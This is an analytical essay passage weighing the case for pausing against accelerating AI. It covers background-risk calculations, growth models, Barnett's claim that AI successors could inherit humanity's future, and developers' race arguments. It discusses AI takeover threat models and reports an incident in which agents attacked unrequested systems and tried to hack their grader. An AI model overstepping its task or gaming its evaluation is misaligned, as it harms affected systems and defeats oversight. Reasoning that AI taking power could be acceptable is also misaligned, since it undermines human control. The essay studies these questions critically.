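Suppose transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a continuous 10 percent a year, the future could last a billion years, and a successful launch ends all background risk. An immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of going well. Waiting does much better:

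| Background risk | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177 years | 1 in 100 million | Almost certain |
| 0.1% a year | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 1% a year | 17 years | 9% | 77% |

In the first row, Bostrom's 2003 argument supports a pause of nearly two centuries, assuming that waiting loses only time. Adding a 0.1 percent annual risk from other dangers shortens that pause by almost 140 years. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from the AI transition by at least roughly a tenth of a percentage point, about a million times the reduction that the 2003 argument requires. Anyone who defends a very long pause by citing the size of the future, without mentioning these other dangers, therefore leaves out a major consideration.

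But the table doesn't support hurrying either. Even with a background risk of 1 percent a year, the best wait is longer than the nine and a half years calculated for the same starting risk on the person-affecting view. An immediate launch is best only if background risk is at least r × p/(1 − p), which is 10 percent a year in this example. At that rate, humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving another decade. The next table gives this threshold for other cases.

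| Yearly fall in transition risk | Risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 50% |

Advocates of immediate launch therefore strengthen their case more by arguing that AI is already fairly safe, or that more time would hardly make it safer, than by giving a frightening account of pandemics.

Nobody knows the true background risk, and a wrong guess lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome. If humanity waits 39 years when the background risk is really 1 percent a year, its chance is 67 percent, compared with 77 percent if it had guessed correctly. If it waits only 17 years when the risk is really 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 89 percent instead of 95. In both cases, waiting is still far better than launching at once.

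The other assumptions have a fairly small effect on the best wait. Someone who shares Bostrom's expectation of growing danger might suppose that the background risk starts at 0.1 percent but doubles every 20 years, which lowers the best wait from 39 years to about 29. If superintelligence would only halve the background risk, and life afterwards would be no better than now, the best wait rises to about 46 years.

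### How the estimates compare

Natural disasters contribute almost nothing to background existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and other mammals have survived. They put the present risk from human activity at 0.1 percent a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern that is more an assumption than a measurement. Ord's guesses in *The Precipice* are close to this. He puts existential risk this century at one in six overall and one in ten from AI, which leaves about 7 percent for everything else, or 0.08 percent a year.

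Estimates for AI are mostly much higher. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adopts, puts the risk at 75 percent if companies go at full speed for the year and a half after AI fully automates software engineering. The same group's proposal for limiting the danger would let each company run a risk of up to 1 percent a month, which equals ten years of background risk on Stern's figure.

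With a background risk of 0.1 percent and safety research that cuts the risk from the AI transition by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 16 years if that risk starts at 5 percent, 23 years if it starts at 10 percent and 43 years if it starts at 75 percent. So people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is could still agree to wait, if they agreed about safety research.

The rate of progress in safety research is the least understood number, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses that nobody has measured it. In the paper's main scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. Progress that fast would cut the best wait in the 50 percent case from 39 years to about two and a half years. If research instead lowered the transition risk by only 1 percent a year, the best wait would be 170 years with a background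 risk of 0.1 percent, but zero with a background risk of 1 percent.

The usual examples, such as a pandemic that killed a billion people or a nuclear war that destroyed every large city, would be horrific, but they would not be existential catastrophes if humanity eventually recovered. People who want AI in order to prevent such disasters have good reason to care about them, though b should include only the probability of a pandemic or war that permanently ends humanity's prospects, which is a small fraction of the total.

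### How growth could make the world safer

Binder treats background risk as given. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later joined by the economist Philip Trammell, asked what makes it rise and fall. His answer, quoted in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, was that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

Part of the reasoning is that faster development shortens the time humanity spends at a dangerous stage of technology. If a stage carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If humanity develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 5 percent. The danger in any one year may rise sooner, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that there are fewer risky years overall.

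Faster development helps only if a safe stage comes afterwards. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, when danger depends only on the level of technology, going faster never lowers the chance of long-term survival. Standing still is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if it continues forever. They imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

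In the model, a higher peak of danger ahead is a stronger reason to move quickly, because humanity has to cross the peak anyway. Someone in the online discussion objects that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. That objection is right if going faster makes the peak higher.

The other part of the reasoning explains why a safe stage might come. More food and better housing are worth some danger to a poor society, but as it grows richer, it has less use for additional goods and more to lose, so it will give up more of its income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this with pollution, which in some economic models rises as a country industrialises and falls once it can afford to clean up. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. If existential risk followed a similar curve, there would be a reason to expect the danger to pass. Thorstad, in *High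 risk, low reward*, thought that people who expect it to pass had mostly failed to provide one.

In the mathematical version, A is the most that a society's technology would let it consume, and x is the share that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for systems to detect pandemics. The yearly danger is:

k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α sets how quickly technology adds danger, and β sets how well sacrifices reduce it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves, so the danger is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, which halves it. When β is larger than α, a growing society can always become safer without becoming poorer. Whether it chooses to do so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Survival is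 possible only if γ is above 1. They use 1.5, a central estimate in economics.

In their simulation, the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year now, peaks in about 25 years and then falls. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small but worthwhile gain. If the advance also added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would do more harm than good, and nearly all published estimates of the risk from AI are well above that.

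### What the growth argument needs

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their result to an acceleration of technology in general, in which vaccines arrive sooner along with the tools for making viruses. They also describe a case in which technology speeds up but safety measures keep arriving on their old schedule, which can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Faster AI could easily fit this case if it gives alignment researchers and regulators less time without speeding up their work to match. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccine technologies and discouraging those that help people engineer pathogens may be better than speeding up or slowing down everything.

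The result also depends on danger coming from the technology a society already has. If the danger comes from introducing new technology, speed may make no difference. Someone who is going to play Russian roulette faces the same risk on Monday as on Friday, and can reduce it only by not playing. A delay would help if someone could use the time to take out the bullet, which is what advocates of a pause hope for. Running several dangerous experiments at once could be worse than running them in sequence, or better if one safety measure covers them all. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a city, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of acceleration on this transition risk is ambiguous, and that never introducing the technology is safest if nothing else is dangerous.

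Finally, the growth argument requires a richer society to spend money on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs consumption against danger correctly, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated what such a planner would spend to reduce the risk from AI. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the next decade, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that the average across 10 million simulations was slightly more than 8 percent, although in about a third of them it was zero, because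 the risk was negligible or money couldn't reduce it. He added that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". These estimates leave out future generations. If he is right, the richest country in the world is not yet spending as much on safety as the growth argument requires.

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the paper than it supports. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, which draws on it, is subtitled "the solution to AI risk". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen's manifesto means society should never sacrifice much for safety, their paper does not support that view.

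In a revised version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises existential risk. They find that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against the view that stopping all technology would be safe, but it doesn't show that the safest rate is the fastest possible, or that AI should be among the technologies that speed up.

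### Jones on growth against extinction

Benefits of AI besides protection from other catastrophes might also outweigh transition risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones weighs the danger of AI against faster economic growth and longer lives.

His first model is a machine that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs but has a 1 percent chance per year of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the machine is worth running. At a 2 percent risk the equivalent loss is 12 percent, so they should switch it off at once.

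At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, people should stop using AI once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If extra consumption loses value slowly (γ = 1), this takes 40 years. Over that time they run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survive, become 55 times as rich. If extra consumption loses value faster (γ = 2), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. In slides that repeat these findings, Jones (2025) explains the difference by noting that nobody needs "a 4th flat screen TV".

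In the second model, the risk occurs only once, at adoption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and a death rate of 1 percent.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they and extinction both change how many years people live. This is close to Bostrom's person-affecting result, and it depends on the same hope that AI will advance medicine enough to lengthen lives.

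Jones also tries giving the future almost full weight. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, the limit on acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. If it also halves the death rate, the limit jumps to 91 percent. This apparent longtermist case for an enormous gamble comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If a fixed *number* of people are born each year instead, doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. If the cosmic endowment limits the total years of life, longer lives mean fewer people, and this reason for the gamble disappears.

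Neither model includes the option of waiting for safer AI. Houlden's extension, an EA Forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds both a possible pause and economic growth from sources other than AI. Including that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who hold back from AI still get richer.

### Does AI make the other dangers worse first?

The argument from other catastrophes is about what superintelligence would do at the end. Before then, less capable AI might raise background risk.

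Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect AI's harms before its large benefits. Most useful work is a chain of tasks, and the slowest task holds up the rest. People still have to test and manufacture a drug that an AI designs in an afternoon. The large benefits therefore come only after AI has taken over nearly every task in the chain, whereas someone who wants to do damage needs to disrupt only one. Jones's example is an AI with superhuman programming skills that helps a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. He told Gilson that the world managed not to push the "red button" during the Cold War, but asked whether anyone could ensure that nobody pushed it if eight billion people had access.

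Jones doesn't estimate how much danger this mechanism adds, and it doesn't apply to every threat. AI that is good at finding software flaws can help the people who repair them, and a better early-warning system for pandemics would be useful long before anyone had automated all of medicine.

If Jones is right, the timing of a pause matters. Suppose AI somewhat short of superintelligence raises background risk from 0.1 percent a year to 1 percent. In the 50 percent case, the best wait is 39 years if humanity pauses before building it, with a 95 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 17 years and a 77 percent chance if humanity pauses afterwards. Bostrom's advice to hurry to human-level AI and pause there looks worse on these figures, but he expects safety research to speed up at that point, which might nearly make up the difference. If the transition risk then fell by 50 percent a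 year, the best wait would be six and a half years, with a 92 percent chance of a good outcome.

Evidence that AI helps attackers is a reason not to build more dangerous systems, but it doesn't always favour caution. A pause won't recall systems that are already in many people's hands, and if those systems have raised the background risk, humanity can safely wait less time for a remedy. In that situation, spending on vaccines, disease monitoring and secure software saves people from other catastrophes and allows more time to make superintelligence safer.

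## The claim that AI successors would keep humanity's cosmic future

An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the stars itself, whereas an extinction-causing asteroid would leave nobody to do so. Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a pause in AI development might go on indefinitely, thinks this difference removes the main longtermist reason for delaying AI.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning about asteroids but argues that machines that wiped out humanity would presumably keep running, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through the universe. He calls this "a catastrophe of replacement". It would kill the eight billion people now alive, but it would not eliminate the 10^23 or more future lives on which Bostrom's argument depends. Faster medical and economic progress could also save or improve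 billions of lives, so Barnett thinks people should weigh those benefits directly against the lives that could be lost. Effective accelerationists are also untroubled by machines replacing biological life, but Barnett treats the deaths as a disaster that must be included in the comparison.

The argument works only if the AI can survive without people. In a reply to Barnett's essay, Toby Tremlett pointed out that a much weaker AI might help someone make a bioweapon that killed everyone, after which the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Like an asteroid strike, such a disaster would leave no successors. Tremlett thinks this unlikely, but under Bostrom's rule even very small risks can justify delay. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, guessed in the same discussion that humanity has a one-in-ten-million chance of going extinct in the next ten years. For a billion-year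 future, Bostrom's rule would justify a ten-year delay if it permanently removed more than a tenth of even that risk.

### Would an AI takeover be an existential catastrophe?

Barnett says Bostrom's original argument was specifically about risks to all intelligent life on Earth. That matches the first half of Bostrom's definition, which covers wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life, but not the second half, which covers drastically curtailing its potential.

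The first half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention humans, so it would include an AI built on Earth. Bostrom could hardly object that such an AI isn't biological, since his estimate of 10^29 potential lives lost per second is made up entirely of simulated minds. In that argument, he wants to maximise the number of worthwhile lives. If AI successors filled the supercluster with such lives, a utilitarian would consider very little lost.

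The second half of Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers successors whose existence is worth little. It refers to *desirable* development, so such a future would be a "flawed realisation", one of his classes of existential risk. Bostrom also had AI in mind from the start. His 2002 paper ranked eleven possible causes of extinction roughly by probability, with a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth.

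Barnett has still found a real gap in the definition. The superintelligence on that list turns the solar system into a giant calculator, which is itself intelligent and from Earth. Taken literally, then, its victory wouldn't annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom seems to have assumed that such a machine's existence has no value, and Barnett questions that assumption.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries to state the premise carefully. She writes that AI replacing *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the AI had the two properties that make humans special, intelligence and sentience. She adds that even replacement by unfeeling machines might not be an existential catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

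She also considers defining the term by how much of the value of humanity's future an event destroys. Nobody could then be sure at the time of a takeover whether it was an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on how the machines' civilisation turned out. If the definition uses expected value instead, people can judge with the evidence they have. Suppose the successors are equally likely to create as much value as humanity would have or none at all. The takeover would immediately halve the expected value, which seems enough to make it an existential catastrophe.

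Whether humans survive doesn't determine whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe. An AI that kept everyone alive and comfortable on Earth but filled every other galaxy with worthless machinery would still have caused one. Barnett's moral judgment depends instead on how AIs gain power. In his comments on LessWrong, he objects to AIs that seize power by force, but thinks a peaceful transfer through legal rights and voluntary trade would probably be good, or at least neutral.

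### A Disneyland without children

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If AI successors also lacked consciousness, a cosmos settled by them would be no better than an empty one.

Barnett replies that this worry rests on a deep confusion about consciousness, because it assumes that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. Some people who share the worry do assume that, but Bostrom doesn't, since he counts simulated minds as lives. Someone can believe that conscious machines are possible and still doubt that whichever machines win a struggle with humanity will be conscious.

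Barnett had given a better answer two years earlier, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, he argues, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it probably isn't a rare accident. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a sophisticated AI might do in much the same way. He suspects it might even be difficult to build a civilisation of advanced AIs that weren't conscious.

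This makes conscious successors plausible, but not certain. The evidence from evolution comes from octopuses and humans, which are both animals that evolved to survive in a body. A commenter on the 2024 essay described a view of AI in which this evidence carries little weight. In that view, an AI is powerful because it can pursue goals, and joy, curiosity and perhaps consciousness itself are separate from that ability. The commenter doubted the view but thought it explained why so many people expect unaligned AIs to lack these qualities.

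The AI successors' lives would also have to be good, not just conscious. Dylan Richardson, replying to the 2026 essay, suggested that AI minds might be far stranger than Barnett allows. They might have experiences only in short episodes that end with each task, or feel agony that eases only when a human approves of their work.

Barnett argues that if people keep control, they will presumably also build vast numbers of AIs, and he expects economic efficiency to determine whether those AIs are conscious, just as it would after an AI takeover. Both futures are then full of machines, which makes it much less obvious that the human-run one contains more good experience. People who stayed in charge could at least find out whether their machines were suffering and change them. They might not do so, though, and Barnett points out that people usually breed other conscious creatures for food.

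### Would the successors want anything worthwhile?

People usually picture an unaligned AI turning everything into paperclips. Barnett quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise profit is as realistic as machines that make their own strange kind of art.

Barnett answers that strange goals don't make a life worthless. A luxury watch has no cosmic importance, but a person who longs for one may still get real satisfaction from having it, and a conscious AI that likes making paperclips could get the same from making them. He also doubts that the goals would be so strange, because developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

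Human preferences also do not match utilitarian goals closely. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather protect a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad on the total utilitarian view, and that its value is plausibly close to neutral.

That conclusion depends partly on where most of the value in the future would come from. Another commenter on the 2024 essay strongly disagreed that it would mostly be a by-product of economic activity, and expected more to come from people who deliberately try to create it. Even a small group of such people could easily produce most of the value. If they had 1 percent of resources and created good lives 1,000 times as efficiently as an economy that does so by accident, they would produce about ten times as much value as the other 99 percent.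 The survival of that minority would then matter more than what the average person wants. Barnett can reply that some AIs might care about conscious experience too, but nobody has shown that they would.

A commenter on the 2026 essay who posts as Denkenberger raised the more basic objection that the loss from a takeover would be limited to eight billion lives only if the AI-run future were worth almost exactly as much as the human-run one. With 10^23 lives at stake, a shortfall of one part in ten trillion would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive.

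The objection shows that the choice probably matters enormously, but not whether an AI-run future would be better or worse. If it is equally likely to be better or worse, and by the same amount, the cosmic stakes cancel out in expectation and the eight billion deaths decide the question after all. Most people seem to think it would be worse. Grilo asked whether the dinosaurs would have thought the same about the animals that replaced them.

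Someone who can't tell which future is better has a reason to wait and find out, since people can hand the universe to AIs later but can't take it back. Barnett rejected a version of this argument in 2024. He says that waiting isn't neutral, because the people now alive will die of old age and the next generation will replace them, and that waiting seems to keep options open only to someone who already thinks human values are special. The first point is true, but it concerns people now alive rather than the cosmic future. The second is weaker than it looks, because a person who trusted humans and AIs equally to make the decision would still prefer to make it with more information, unless people would learn nothing by waiting.

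### Only delaying the inevitable

Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover today wouldn't secure human control for billions of years. If people are going to lose control eventually, prevention only gives them a little more time on Earth, by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thought eventual loss of control was likely, but answered that Barnett's argument works only if the loss is certain. Even if the chance of losing control anyway is 99.9999999 percent, the one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it, multiplied by 10^23 lives, comes to 10^14 lives, more than 10,000 times the number of people now alive.

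The break-even rule from the 2003 argument can include both men's doubts. Let v be the average value of an AI-run future as a fraction of a human-run one, and let q be the chance that human control would last if people prevented a takeover now. Preventing it then saves q × (1 − v) of the future's value, and a delay of d years is worthwhile if

(cut in the risk of takeover) × q × (1 − v) > d/T

where T is how long the future could last. The table assumes a billion years and a ten-year delay.

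| Value of an AI-run future compared with a human-run one | Chance that human control would last | Cut in the risk of takeover that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | 1 in 100 million |
| 90% | Certain | 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Barnett's two points do weaken the case for delay, by a factor of a million in the last row. But for someone who accepts the rest of Bostrom's reasoning, only a reduction that large would mean that a ten-year delay has to cut the risk by a whole percentage point to be worthwhile. The prospect of AI successors replacing humanity doesn't by itself undermine most of the longtermist argument, unless one also has almost no confidence that human control would last.

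One could believe in numbers that low. Nobody can measure q or v, and people tend to distrust a calculation that depends on a one-in-a-billion chance. Barnett says that predicting a permanent effect on the far future is "an extraordinarily strong claim", which people would immediately doubt if it were about housing policy, where experts disagree about effects even twenty or thirty years ahead.

Housing is a poor comparison, though, because extinction, unlike demolishing a building, can't be reversed. Some distant effects are also easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, imagined someone five million years ago trying to predict how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. The observer couldn't have predicted the details, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that chimpanzee numbers would fall.

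Barnett's own position also contains some tension. To show that an AI takeover wouldn't be an astronomical loss, he needs a forecast about the very distant future: that AIs would probably build a civilisation and could spread through the cosmos. If the far future is as unpredictable as he says, he can't rely on that forecast. He could drop it and argue from unpredictability alone, which would arguably make a stronger essay.

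### The delays Barnett would accept

Barnett thinks delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He does not think a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that probability by only one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

Both judgments are easy if we count only deaths, at the present rate of about 62 million a year. Ten percentage points of extinction risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, far more than die in a year. One percentage point amounts to 80 million, far fewer than the roughly 620 million who die in a decade. To break even, a delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points per year. Since that is much less than ten, a person who shares Barnett's values but is more worried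 about AI could support a pause of several years.

The calculation assumes that AI would start saving everyone at once. Guthmann objected that new drugs take at least about seven years to win approval, and that the class of drugs behind the recent weight-loss treatments took about half a century to develop. He accused Barnett of treating the harms of AI as unknowable and the benefits as guaranteed. Barnett answers that neither is plausible without the other, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to cure ageing. That argument works for capability, but as another reader pointed out, curing ageing is a narrow target, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale.

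Barnett's argument from these exchange rates to acceleration relies on two factual beliefs, that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay wouldn't make extinction much less likely. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. This describes those technologies well, but none of them could have killed everyone before engineers had a chance to fix it. The commenter titotal argued that if people learn by adapting to each new version, a faster pace gives them less time to adapt.

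### A premise rejected in the open

Barnett would object to the longtermist case even if AI successors were worthless. In a LessWrong comment, he writes that giving significant weight to more than 10^23 potential people makes the billions of people now alive negligible by comparison, which he calls "a ghastly moral stance". He adds that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, but that he would reject longtermism even if the risk were higher.

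He also denies that ordinary people are longtermists, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its simplest form. But participants in the same study did find it uniquely bad when extinction meant losing a utopian future.

In the 2024 essay, Barnett argues that three moral views have different implications for delaying AI. A total utilitarian should be unsure whether delay is good. Someone who wants to preserve the human species as such should favour delay whenever the risk to the species isn't negligible. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now should probably oppose delay if the risk of extinction is below about one in three, though a brief pause that made AI much safer might still be worthwhile. He finds the first and third views the most compelling and rejects the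 second as speciesist, meaning that it favours one species for its own sake. But a person can want humanity to continue because they care about its languages, families and unfinished projects, without thinking that other minds matter less.

Barnett reports Bostrom's conclusion correctly, says why he disagrees, and doesn't claim Bostrom's authority for acceleration, so it would be wrong to accuse him of selective reading. But he describes the 2003 paper loosely. He says Bostrom weighs future lives against billions of lives that faster progress would save, when the main argument weighs them against future lives that delay would prevent from ever starting. He also leaves out curtailed potential. The omission matters more, because it makes Bostrom's argument seem not to apply to AI at all. However, Barnett goes on to discuss whether the successors' lives would have value, so readers can judge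 for themselves.

His complaint also applies to some advocates of caution. Anyone who cites Bostrom's maxim against AI only on the grounds that humans might die out also has to explain why the machines' future would be worse.

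## Building first for the sake of safety or national survival

Barnett argues that an AI takeover would destroy less of the future's value than longtermists think. Many AI developers fear a takeover much more than he does, and give that fear as a reason to build advanced AI first. They expect someone to build superintelligence whatever they do, and they want the builder to be careful or on their own side.

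A single company can choose whether to take part in developing superintelligence, but not whether the world gets it. An argument for hurrying can therefore be sound for one developer even when all of them would do better to slow down together.

### Why careful developers joined the race

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Their announcement said that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used badly, and that it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's 2018 charter was more explicit, saying that policy work and advocacy wouldn't be enough, so OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. OpenAI also promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project came close to building AGI first.

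In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The company argued in a 2023 statement that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers would struggle to solve them without access to such systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless.

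The careful-developer argument doesn't need the cosmic cost of delay. Someone can accept Bostrom's whole 2003 argument and still join the race, provided that joining lowers the total risk. Suppose a careless company has a probability k of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a lower probability c. If the careful company joins, it finishes first with probability p, but the extra competition adds d to the risk from both. Joining then lowers the total risk when:

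p × (k − c) > d

In the table, k is 40 percent, c is 20 percent and p is 50 percent.

| What the careful company does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 40% |
| Joins, and nobody speeds up | 30% |
| Joins, and competition adds 5 points to both companies' risks | 35% |
| Joins, and competition adds 15 points | 45% |
| Joins, and the two then agree to slow down, which halves both risks | 15% |

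The company has to estimate k − c itself, and its founders have obvious reasons to judge themselves too favorably. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023, after leaving OpenAI. They can't all have been right that the world needed a more careful competitor. There is also some evidence that d is well above zero. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and rushed to release a rival chatbot. Google would have continued developing AI without OpenAI, but perhaps more slowly.

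In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei gives a different reason for being at the frontier. He writes that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. The aim is for competitors to feel pressure to copy those practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

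In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that it could spread good practices from second place. That seems right, because a company probably has to be near the frontier to attract the best recruits but doesn't have to push it forward.

### Does early development prevent a sudden jump?

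In February 2023, Altman made another safety argument for speed in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Like Bostrom and Barnett, he worried that chips would keep improving during a delay and that AI might then leap ahead by using the spare computing power, which researchers call a computing overhang. He thought building AGI sooner would probably make later progress more gradual and leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

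Early AI development helped to create the stock of computing power that it was supposed to pre-empt. The argument works if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whether or not anyone is building powerful AI, but building it sped up that growth. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, earned about $15 billion from data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and about $115 billion two years later, largely because AI had become so useful. In January 2025 Altman himself announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, at the White House.

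How much an overhang grows during a pause depends on how fast computing prices fall and whether companies keep investing in chips. If the price of computing halves every two or three years, as Barnett reports, a developer with a fixed budget can buy four to eight times as much after six years. If investment also keeps growing, the increase is much larger. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and six years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 150. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that stops training but lets companies keep buying chips for their products, and a weaker objection to a pause that also limits chips.

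Research methods can accumulate in the same way. Lifland reports that postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what a pause stops matters more than its official length.

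Altman's hope for gradual progress also looks doubtful. Amodei says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Nobody can know whether a later start would have led to an even sharper jump. But an industry with automated researchers can put a large stock of chips to work immediately. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that more computing power in such an industry means more AI researchers running more experiments at once. Anyone who wants to avoid a sudden jump therefore has a reason to slow data centre construction, which few advocates of speed propose.

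### The call to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across companies and countries. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

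Amodei went further on 12 September, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping. He cited the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

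His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

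Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause. Amodei's argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but a pause in 2023 could also have given people time to develop inspection methods, negotiate treaties and set up regulators, none of which needed a more capable model.

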